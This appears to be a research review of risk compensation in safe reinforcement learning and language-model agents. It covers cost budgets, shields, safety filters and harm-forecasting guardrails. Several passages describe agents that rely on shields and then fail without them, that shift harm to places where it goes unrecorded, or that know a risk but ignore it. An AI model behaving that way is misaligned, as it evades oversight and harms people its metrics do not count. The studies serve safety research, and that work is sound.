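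|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 0.7 |
| Goal | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 6.6 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| Button | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Push | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Raising the cost limit by 15 units increased average cost by about 15.6, from 8.8 to 24.4. In the Goal task, a 60% cut in hazard would have lowered cost from 9.1 to 3.6 if the robots had kept the behaviour they learned at the lower limit. With the behaviour they learned at the higher limit, cost after the same cut would be 10.2. Cost would therefore rise by 1.1 instead of falling by 5.4, which gives an offset share of 1.2.

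The theory predicts a share of 1 for every task. Shares above 1 arise because the agents left more of the small budget unused than of the large one. With only ten runs per setting, only Button's share is clearly different from 1.

In the other four tasks, simulated walking robots earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast. The cost limits were 25 and 400, and raising the limit from 25 to 400 is equivalent to cutting the hazard to a sixteenth. The implied offset shares range from 0.7 to 1.1.

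The rewards fit the theory less well. A budget agent should take more risk only where that earns more reward, but in three of the eight tasks the agents with the larger budget earned no more than the others. The one-legged Hopper robot had a return of about 1,683 under both limits, while its cost rose from 25 to 358. More reward was available, since agents with a well-chosen fixed λ averaged 1,980 at a cost of 429. A likely explanation is that λ falls when cost is below the limit, so the agent has little incentive to choose the safer of two policies that earn about the same. If so, a budget agent can cancel out a safety gain by taking more risk, without earning more reward.

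### When agents miss the limit

Runs can differ widely even when their average cost is close to the limit. With a limit of 400, the HalfCheetah robot's average cost was 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so some runs probably ended far above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Adding a proportional term did not reliably help in tests by Spoor and colleagues. In the Goal task, agents with the term averaged a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. They tried only one setting of the controller, without the derivative term, so the result is better evidence of how much tuning the remedy needs than of whether it can work.

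Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute many of the violations they saw in existing methods to oscillation near the limit. Their method gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus grows as the agent gets further below it, but levels off to avoid rewarding excessive caution. They report that agents trained this way stayed within a range of limits on two navigation tasks.

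Very small limits cause a different problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 0.5 in several simple tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in any of them, probably because λ adjusted too slowly. Each update to λ is proportional to the excess cost, so λ needs many updates to grow when costs are small. A safety improvement that shrinks every cost could slow λ in the same way unless the designers also increased the constant in its update.

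### A fixed multiplier is not always a fixed price

Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ. This seems to test the fixed-penalty agent, for which halving λ has the same effect on behaviour as halving the hazard. As expected, agents with a lower λ accepted more cost in all eight tasks.

But λ in these runs was not a price in units of reward. Spoor and colleagues used a technique from Stooke and colleagues that rescales the cost part of each training step. The software measures how strongly reward and cost each pull on the policy, and multiplies the cost pull by the ratio of the two:

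β = strength of reward pull ÷ strength of cost pull

At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull equally strongly, whatever units the designers chose for them. The effective weight on a unit of cost is λ × β, which changes during training.

This rescaling would remove the incentive to compensate for a softer bumper. If the hazard halves, the cost pull halves but β doubles, so the training step stays the same. In the warehouse example, a robot with a true fixed penalty responded to a halved hazard with an offset share of 1.25. With rescaling, the robot would have no reason to speed up, so the share would be 0. Doubling every reward would also leave the direction of the training step unchanged. The choice to rescale can therefore decide whether an agent compensates, and these runs can't be used to estimate offset shares under a true fixed penalty.

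A different kind of rescaling can weaken a penalty's effect in language-model agents. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on office-style tasks where acting without a check usually works but occasionally causes serious harm. They used GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same request and divides the differences in score by their spread. Once a penalty accounts for most of the spread, increasing the penalty hardly changes the training step.

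In one set of tasks, models trained this way caused harm in about 99% of the episodes that contained a hazard. Multiplying the penalties by eight lowered that rate only to 94–96%. In the theory, a fixed-penalty agent would have become much more careful.

Dong and colleagues also tried a budget, with a multiplier that grew while the harm rate was above its limit. The harm rate stayed at 97% to 99% in the same tasks. In their second set of tasks, it fell from 99% to 68% for one model and from 86% to 72% for another, but rose from 86% to 91% for the third. Their conclusion that the budget made little difference is too sweeping for this second set.

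### Larger rewards

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule that λ must grow in proportion to the rewards. They trained the point-like robot with a limit of 25 and multiplied its rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Without rescaling, the agents learned very differently. With rewards ten times as large, λ behaved as if its update constant were a tenth of its actual value and had not reached its full level by the end of training. When Stooke and colleagues increased the constant in proportion to the rewards, the learning curves matched again. This supports the theory's account of how λ must grow.

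With rescaling, the cost and reward curves were nearly identical at all three reward scales. This is useful to engineers, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary budget agents are unaffected by larger rewards, because rescaling removes the differences in reward size before the agent learns.

Each agent's reward scale also stayed fixed during training, so the runs don't show how much extra harm an agent would do if its rewards jumped partway through. λ rose slowly in the runs with large rewards, which suggests that, without rescaling, cost could stay above the limit for a long time after such a jump.

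### Lava pits and cliffs

Simple navigation tasks clearly show the choice between safety and speed. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. The shortest route is a narrow bridge between the pits, and a longer path goes around them. Random noise disturbs every movement, so crossing the bridge is risky.

The agent has a safety critic, a second neural network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. The agent cannot take actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold, so the critic works partly as a shield. The agent went around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and between them when it was 0.2, with the same noise. Srinivasan and colleagues saw this consistently across several trials, but they show example paths and do not report how often each agent fell into a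 pit.

The threshold allows any route whose danger is low enough, much as the warehouse robot may drive at any speed from which it can stop within 8 metres. If the noise fell and the critic learned about the change, the bridge could pass even the stricter threshold, and the agent could start to use the bridge. The experiment varied only the threshold, so it did not test this prediction.

The cliff walk, an exercise in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, poses a similar choice. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. While learning, the agent makes a random move one time in ten. A learning method called Sarsa takes these random moves into account, so an agent trained with it learns a path well away from the edge. Q-learning values each path as if no more random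 moves will follow, so the agent learns to walk along the edge and sometimes falls off.

If the designers gradually reduce the random moves to zero, Sarsa's path also moves to the edge, which is the shortest route. The danger comes from the agent's own experimenting, but slippery ground would create the same trade-off. Suppose the edge path passes ten squares beside the cliff, and at each one the agent has a probability p of slipping over. The agent then loses about 10 × p × 100 = 1,000p points per walk to falls. Walking one row further back takes two extra steps, and the agent falls only if it slips twice in a row. The detour is worthwhile if p is above about 0.2%.

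At p = 2.5%, the agent takes the detour and falls on about 0.6% of its walks. If better grip cuts p by a factor of 25, to 0.1%, the agent moves to the edge and falls on about 1% of its walks, an offset share of about 1.6. As with the warehouse robot's two routes, the share is large because the agent switches paths all at once.

*Beyond Expectations* (2024) trained agents on a cliff walk with random slips, but varied the learning method, not how slippery the ground was. A standard method and one designed to avoid bad outcomes both earned an average return of about 0.48, but the standard one fell more often. When two paths are worth nearly the same on average, a small change in the hazard or the reward could make an agent switch from one to the other.

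Dong and colleagues observed a switch of this kind in a single-decision task. When the risky choice never paid off, a GRPO agent learned to make the safe choice. When the risky choice usually paid off and ended in catastrophe 10% of the time, the agent learned to take the risk. This change is close to lowering the hazard for a fixed-penalty agent, and the agent responded in the predicted direction. However, the risky choice also became more rewarding, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of safety. An agent trained with their own method, which gives much more weight to the worst outcomes, kept making the safe choice.

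### The missing experiment

The tests with different limits come closest to showing compensation in budget agents, but they mimic only protection that makes every accident milder. Better brakes, for example, would also change how a robot moves and which routes it can take safely. Except in the two tasks where Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through, the agents learned from scratch under each limit, so those results don't show how an already trained agent would adapt.

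Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, then increased the friction of its feet and continued training with the safety critic and a multiplier. More grip might make falls less likely, but the robot had a target speed of 0.4 metres per second and little reason to exceed it. The test therefore could not show whether the robot would use the extra grip to run faster.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) moved the hazardous areas after 600,000 training steps and then trained the agents further. This tests how agents adapt to a new pattern of danger, but the new layouts left different amounts of safe space, and the paper warns against comparing success rates between them. Measuring an offset share requires a comparison in which the same behaviour would cause a known, smaller amount of harm.

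The difficulty levels in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of safety tasks built on the video game *Doom*, have a similar limitation. In one task, where the agent collects weapons and carries them back to its starting point, the harder levels add obstacles, decoy items and acid pits, which change the available rewards and routes as well as the danger. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on progressively harder levels, whereas a safety improvement would make the task less dangerous.

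An agent can also face less danger because it has become more skilled. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent built to be cautious early in training and to accept more risk as its performance improves. On a simulated two-legged walking task, it failed less often than every other agent at every stage of training. By the end, it failed a quarter as often as an agent indifferent to risk and a seventh as often as an agent with a constant level of caution. The agent became safer even though it compensated for its growing skill, but its environment never changed.

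## What happens when the agent misjudges danger or a shield catches its errors?

The calculations for the warehouse robot assumed that its estimate of danger was exactly right. A real agent learns its estimate from past costs or in a simulator, and the estimate can be wrong. Some of Munich's taxi drivers made the same mistake when they overestimated their anti-lock brakes.

### When the estimate of danger is wrong

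Suppose the true hazard is 2 but each robot estimates it as 1. The budget robot, with its limit of 8, drives at 2.83, which would be the right speed if the estimate were correct. Its actual cost is 16. The fixed-penalty robot drives at 3, and its actual cost is 18. With a correct estimate, each would have driven at 2 and had a cost of 8.

| Estimated hazard (true hazard 2) | Budget speed | Budget cost | Fixed-penalty speed | Fixed-penalty cost |
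|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 16 | 3 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 5.66 | 64 | 4.8 | 46.1 |

Each time the hazard estimate halves, the budget robot's true cost doubles, until going faster no longer benefits the robot. The fixed-penalty robot does slightly worse than the budget robot after a small error but better after a large one, because extra speed earns it less and less. A robot with a speed limit of 2 is unaffected. But a rule that the robot must always be able to stop within 8 metres doesn't protect against the error, because the robot would apply the rule using the wrong hazard estimate, drive at 2.83 and need 16 metres to stop.

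These errors don't always change the offset share. A budget robot whose estimate is always half the true hazard causes a cost of 16 both before and after a safety improvement, so its share is 1, the same as for an accurate robot. The share rises when the estimated hazard falls by a larger proportion than the true hazard. Suppose new brakes cut the true hazard from 2 to 1.5, but the robot's estimate drops from 2 to 1. Its cost would have fallen from 8 to 6 if its behavior hadn't changed, but it rises to 12 instead, which makes the offset share 3.

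During training, measured costs can correct the budget robot's speed even if its hazard estimate never improves. Its cost is 16 against a limit of 8, so λ rises from 1.12 until it reaches 2. The robot's speed depends on λ times the estimated hazard, so a λ of 2 with an estimate of 1 has the same effect as a λ of 1 with the correct estimate of 2. The robot slows to a speed of 2 and its cost returns to 8. The fixed-penalty robot slows down only if the measured costs improve its estimate.

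Neither correction works once training stops. A frozen policy no longer uses λ. The owner can keep recording a cost of 16 on every run, but the robot won't adjust until someone retrains it or intervenes. This is a particular risk for robots that learn in simulation. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the gap between simulation and reality can lead a trained policy to violate safety limits in use.

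### Learned cost estimates that run too low

The correction during training also depends on λ responding to measured cost. Some agents instead adjust λ using a critic, a neural network that predicts the total future cost of an action. This is common in off-policy methods, which need fewer trials because they reuse data from earlier versions of the policy. Those data don't directly show how much harm the current version does.

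*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a small error in the critic can matter so much. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly. But training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate just below it, λ falls when it should rise.

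The errors also tend to go in one direction. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent trying to reduce cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9, although the true cost is 10 whichever action the agent picks. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. In general:

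average of the lowest estimate ≤ lowest true cost

The critic then uses these low figures to learn the cost of earlier actions, so the bias can spread and build up.

Wu and colleagues found that a standard off-policy budget agent severely underestimated costs and kept to its limit poorly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in constrained policy optimisation and in the PID controller from Stooke and colleagues. On several tasks, the critics' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average cost of 1,000 actual runs. Dangerous states therefore looked safe, so agents explored them for the reward.

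Budget agents don't necessarily end training above their limits, however. The PPO-Lagrangian agents that Spoor and colleagues trained mostly finished near their limits, and the usual version of that method adjusts λ from measured costs. Low estimates matter more when nothing else in the training procedure checks them.

Most remedies make the critic deliberately pessimistic. Wu and colleagues train several critics on the same data and use:

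cautious estimate = average estimate + k × standard deviation

Here k sets the degree of caution. If two critics estimate 6 and 10, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so with k = 2 the cautious estimate is 12. An agent with a limit of 10 would hold back. The critics' estimates usually differ most for situations that were rare in training, so the agent is most cautious in those situations.

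This caution can reduce reward because it rules out some safe policies. Wu and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective that steadies the policy near the limit. As the agent collects more data there, the critics' estimates converge and the safety margin shrinks. In their tests, the complete method earned about as much reward as leading on-policy methods while using far less data and violating its limits less during training.

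Gao and colleagues instead give the agent a memory of states where it recently incurred a cost. They raise a new state's estimated cost according to how closely it resembles those states, and reduce the increase if the estimates become too high. Across eight simulated tasks, this greatly reduced violations with little or no loss of reward. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so caution apparently helps most when it is concentrated on dangerous states.

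Other methods apply similar ideas to agents that learn only from stored data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average, while *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. But pessimism does not guarantee safety. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports some failures even when the permitted probability of failure was zero, mainly because the critic was still inaccurate early in training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists underestimated cost as a frequent cause of violations in off-policy methods.

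A pessimistic critic should also delay risk compensation. If an agent can detect that it has new brakes, its critics' estimates of what the brakes can do will differ at first, and the agent will drive cautiously. As the estimates converge with experience, it will speed up. Measuring the offset share in the first week could therefore underestimate it.

### Harm that the cost leaves out

Even a perfect cost estimate covers only the harm that designers count. Gao and colleagues took their costs directly from a simulator, and they caution that costs in real applications may be noisy and may not reflect how bad a situation is.

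Suppose the warehouse robot's cost counts only damage to shelves, but its speed also endangers workers. At speed x, the workers suffer x² units of unrecorded harm per run. With a hazard of 2, the budget robot drives at 2 and causes 8 units of recorded harm and 4 of unrecorded harm. Its owner then fits a bumper that halves the damage to shelves but does not protect workers. The robot speeds up to 2.83, so recorded harm stays at 8 and unrecorded harm rises to 8. Total harm rises from 12 to 16, whereas at the old speed it would have fallen to 8. The offset share is 1 for recorded harm and 2 for all harm.

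The workers are like the pedestrians in Robertson's account of Peltzman's results. Harm to them was a side effect of the robot speeding up and didn't require it to target anyone.

An agent can also meet its limit by shifting harm to places where it isn't recorded. Suppose the main aisle earns the robot 30 points per run, with 8 units of recorded harm and 1 of unrecorded harm. A route through the packing area earns 26 points, with 4 units of recorded harm and 10 of unrecorded harm. With a limit of 8 on recorded harm, the robot uses the main aisle. If the owner lowers the limit to 4, it switches to the packing area. Recorded harm halves, as the owner wanted, but total harm rises from 9 to 14.

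The comparison with drivers has limits. Most drivers care at least somewhat about hitting a pedestrian, and the law gives them another reason to care. The robot gives no weight to unrecorded harm, so it would accept any amount of such harm for a slightly higher reward. Researchers could test whether harm had shifted to pedestrians because governments count deaths outside vehicles. The robot's owner would have to record injuries to workers before running a similar test.

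### How a shield works

Designers can also add a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks dangerous actions whatever the agent's own estimates are. Guardrails on language models play a similar role. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one. The designers supply a model of how the environment behaves, a rule such as "never enter the lava", and the highest risk they will accept. For each action in each situation, software calculates:

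risk of an action = probability of breaking the rule after taking it, if every later action is as safe as possible

A pre-shield limits the agent's options to actions whose risk is low enough before the agent chooses. If no action qualifies, it offers the least risky one. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces a choice that is too risky with a safer one, such as braking.

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in a small grid world where the agent could slip into lava. The shields kept it some distance from the lava and prevented nearly all falls during training. Agents without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but they kept falling in.

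A shield of this kind allows risk compensation, as the safety critic's threshold does in the lava-pit task. If the ground becomes less slippery, the agent can walk closer to the lava, but only after the designers recalculate the risks.

### Why a shielded agent may not learn to be careful

Suppose a robot comes to a blind corner. If it goes slowly, it earns 10 points and crashes 1% of the time. If it goes fast, it earns 12 points and crashes 20% of the time. Each crash subtracts 100 points. Without a shield, going slowly averages 10 − 1 = 9 points and going fast averages 12 − 20 = −8, so the robot learns to slow down.

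With a post-shield that always brakes in time, the slow approach is worth 10 points and the fast one 12, ignoring the moment lost to braking. The robot learns to rush every corner and never crashes. If the owner later removes the shield and the robot has stopped learning, it will crash at 200 corners in every 1,000, compared with 10 before it had a shield.

That is a simple form of risk compensation. A pre-shield can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. It stops the agent from trying the fast approach, so the agent never learns that the approach is dangerous. The agent's network still assigns the fast approach some value, which may be too high once the shield is gone. This agent takes more risk because it lacks experience, not because it has learned that protection makes risk less harmful.

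### Taking the shield away

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to be safe while protected by a shield. They used a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or cut off its opponent. The shield calculated the risk of collision several moves ahead and blocked corridors where it was too high. In some versions, the agent also lost 100 points for every blocked action, the same penalty as for losing a game.

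Shielded agents earned more reward during training. The researchers regularly paused training and had each agent play 1,000 games with no shield. In most tests, agents that had trained without a shield had fewer collisions than agents that had trained with one, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for each blocked action.

The table shows the final results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. These results are wins, which also depend on eating apples quickly, but the collision results showed the same pattern.

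| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, shield off | Wins in 1,000 games, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty of 100 | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty of 100 | 741 | 925 |

After the shield was removed, the agent that had trained with it but without a penalty won 208 fewer games, while the agent that had trained without a shield won 43 fewer. The penalty narrowed this gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, while a shielded agent loses them for a move that might have led to a crash several steps later, which may make the danger harder to learn. A strict shield with the penalty did markedly reduce collisions for a second agent, whose rewards favoured eating apples over attacking.

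In a different set of tasks, training behind a shield left agents safer after its removal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested agents with incomplete information about their situation in six grid worlds. They either removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 training episodes or phased it out by applying it with a steadily falling probability. The table shows the average number of safety violations per task.

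| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |

Phasing out the shield lets the agent experience occasional bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most. The count during learning was low partly because the shield was still in use, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agent had learned to be careful. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also suggests using a shield early in training and gradually removing it.

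Even when the shield was removed suddenly, agents committed about half as many violations as agents trained without one, the opposite of the *Snake* result. One likely reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was gone, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs immediately. The tasks also differed. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. The shield let agents find rewards they would otherwise rarely have seen. In *Snake*, agents could learn the game well without a shield, so the unshielded agents were much harder to beat.

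Both studies used shields that removed unsafe actions from the agent's choices. Their results are therefore better evidence of how missing experience affects an agent than of whether an agent rushes because a shield will stop it.

### Charging for corrections

The drone in Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, could propose any action, and a filter then changed unsafe ones as little as possible. The simulated drone earned reward for following a figure-of-eight path, but parts of the path lay slightly outside the area where it was allowed to fly. Safety and reward therefore conflicted directly. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward:

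penalty = α × (size of the correction)²

The maximum return was 250. They tested each trained drone with and without the filter.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone relied on the filter so heavily that it could barely follow the path without it. At α = 10, it flew equally well on average with and without the filter, although its results varied much more without it. The strongest penalty reduced the return a little, probably because the drone became too cautious.

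The penalty worked less well for safety. Without the filter, every group of drones broke the flight limits, though drones trained with a higher α did so less often. An owner who looked only at the return would think the drone trained at α = 10 no longer needed its filter.

The blind corner shows why a weak penalty may achieve little. Behind a perfect shield, rushing 1,000 corners earns 2,000 more points than taking them slowly and triggers 190 more corrections. Rushing therefore remains the better choice until the penalty exceeds about 10.5 points per correction, at which point the robot slows down. But even a large enough penalty can fail, as the *Snake* agents show, because the agent also has to learn which of its choices led to the correction.

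An agent can also come to rely less on a shield without being penalized for its corrections. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, trained a simulated car to drift around bends while a filter kept it on the track. The filter made large corrections early in training and much smaller ones later. The car lost reward for straying from its path, so driving safely also earned it more reward. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, the filter could be removed to save computing time. The smaller corrections are encouraging, but they don't show what the car would do in a rare situation where it still needed a large one.

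### When reliance is harmless

If the shield stays on, an agent may not need to be safe without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the best performance an agent can achieve. The filter intervenes only when an action could take the agent to a state from which it might be unable to avoid failure.

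The filter replaces any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one, so no policy can earn more with the filter than the best safe policy. It leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still follow the best safe policy. The highest reward with the filter therefore equals the highest reward that safe behaviour can earn. An agent that learns with the filter on can approach that level without ever learning what is dangerous.

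Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks. Before each action, one filter checked that the car could still stop safely. It allowed no safety violations in training, and the agents earned at least as much reward as those trained by other methods. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter.

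The proof applies only if the agent starts in a safe state, the environment doesn't change, and the same perfect filter stays on in deployment. It doesn't cover the agent's behaviour without the filter, so it is compatible with the *Snake* and drone results, in which agents did worse once the protection was gone.

Real shields sometimes miss, so the table shows the blind corner again with shields that prevent different shares of impending crashes. The robot loses 100 points for each crash that still happens, loses nothing when the shield corrects it, and learns whichever approach earns more points.

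| Crashes the shield prevents | What the robot learns | Crashes per 1,000 corners if it stayed careful | Actual crashes | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Slow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | Fast | 1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 95% | Fast | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | Fast | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a shield, the careful robot crashes 10 times. The worst shield in the table prevents 90% of crashes, which is just enough for the robot to get more reward by rushing. The robot stays careful with a shield that prevents 80%, and a perfect shield prevents every crash even if the robot rushes. Between 80% and 100%, a better shield can lead to more crashes, so its owner can't judge it only by the percentage of crashes it prevents.

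A shield that was once perfect can also go out of date. If its model assumes a hazard of 1 and spilled oil raises the true hazard to 2, a shield meant to guarantee stopping within 8 metres will allow a speed at which the robot needs 16 metres to stop. An agent that had learned to judge the danger itself might slow down anyway, but one that has always relied on the shield has no reason to.

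## Do language-model agents take more risk when they are protected or pressed for results?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a payment or publishing a report, as well as writing text. It can read about a new safeguard or a larger reward in its instructions, whereas a robot has to learn from experience that its brakes are better or that its deliveries earn more reward. In tests, some kinds of pressure to get results have made several of these agents break more rules, but others have not. There is much less evidence that protection makes them careless.

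### Training with a reward model and a cost model

Developers can train a language model to trade reward against cost much as they train a robot. The usual starting point is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with that second model. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, Safe RLHF splits the feedback in two. Judgements about helpfulness train a reward model, and judgements about harm train a cost model. The problem is then:

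maximise average reward − β × (drift from the original model), subject to average cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the cost limit, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit, so the model is a budget agent during this training.

Some later methods keep this approach. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a very small model with 70 million parameters. Other methods change it. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high confidence that the model meets its limit, SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and LARA (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates an answer.

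*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit. Under this penalty, an agent could respond to better brakes like a budget agent but take more risk when rewards rise. With a limit of 8 and a penalty of 1.5 per unit above it, the warehouse robot's cost stays at 8 when the hazard halves from 2 to 1, so its offset share is 1. If its rewards double while the hazard stays at 2, the penalty is too small to hold it at the limit, and its cost rises to 11.5.

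Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small vision-language model under two budgets, which allowed it to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. Han also varied the harm budget, using a scoring model whose averages were fairly accurate. With harm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the trained model helped with 6.5%, 7.6% and 12.0% of harmful requests in a separate test.

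These figures give a rough offset share, because doubling a budget permits the same behaviour as halving the hazard. Suppose a new filter stops half of all harmful answers at random, and only the rest count towards a 10% budget. If the model kept the behaviour it learned under the 10% budget without the filter, 3.8% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer past the filter. With the behaviour it learned under the 20% budget, 6.0% would, an offset share of about 0.6. The same calculation for a budget doubled from 5% to 10% gives about 0.2. In theory, the share should be 1 on the training requests, but Han measured harm on different requests, where the budget did not directly apply.

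Han also found two ways in which a budget can fail. The multiplier responds to the scoring model's average, so if that average is wrong, training aims for the wrong rate:

true rate at which the multiplier settles = budget − scoring error

One scoring model overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting a 10% refusal budget would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model being trained to refuse less, even though it was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests. It helped with 7.6% of harmful test requests, compared with 8.9% after training without a budget. Once Han corrected the scores, the 7.6% fell to 4.8%.

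The other failure comes from GRPO, the training method that also weakened penalties in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. In Han's setup, an answer to a harmful request earns a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is its scored harm and λ is the multiplier. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread. Both grow in proportion to 1 + λ, so the multiplier cancels out. In Han's runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet harm was 10.2%, slightly higher than without a budget. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training models that control robots, avoids the problem by rescaling the reward and the safety penalty separately before applying the multiplier.

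### What remains after training

Most deployed agents have no explicit multiplier, and one used in training plays no part in the finished model. Any compensation must therefore come from learned habits or from information in the prompt. Like the frozen robot's hazard sensor, the prompt helps only if the model has been trained to respond to it.

Learned caution can survive a change in what training rewards. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety they had gained. Another model simulated the results of their actions during training. An agent that fully adapted to the new objective would have dropped any caution that made it less helpful. These agents may have needed more training to adapt fully, or the safe action may often have been just as helpful.

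An agent can also know about a danger and ignore it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models released between 2023 and early 2025 on 328 risky situations. When asked whether an action described in general terms was risky, every model said yes more than 98% of the time, but the models acted completely safely in only 5 to 26% of the same situations. Because all the situations were risky, a model that tended to answer yes would have looked well informed. Even so, the gap shows why an unsafe action is poor evidence of compensation, since an agent that does not connect what it knows to what it does is not weighing danger against reward.

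Tang and colleagues also found that adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9% to 54%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 5% to 17%.

### Forecasts of harm

A company might try to protect an agent with a second model that predicts whether a planned action will cause harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea. In the optional version, the agent decided whether to ask for a forecast and could ignore it. In the enforced version, software checked the agent's actions and blocked those with a high forecast risk, much like a shield in reinforcement learning.

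The table shows safety adherence in office-style digital tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well agents kept within limits on tools, data and information sharing.

| Model | Adherence without forecasts | Change, optional forecasts | Change, enforced forecasts | Runs where the agent asked for an optional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | −3.41 | +8.29 | 47% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | −1.87 | +10.09 | 42% |
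| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | +0.61 | +2.69 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | +2.61 | +5.78 | 25% |

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen without forecasts three times and got 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, a range of two points. GPT-5.6-Terra's score rose with optional forecasts, but the researchers recorded no case in which a forecast led it to replace an unsafe action with a safe one. In a separate set of household tasks, the same model never asked for a forecast, yet its rate of confirmed safe success fell from 27.5% to 22% when forecasts were available. Random variation is the simpler explanation for this drop, although having the tool might have made the model less careful.

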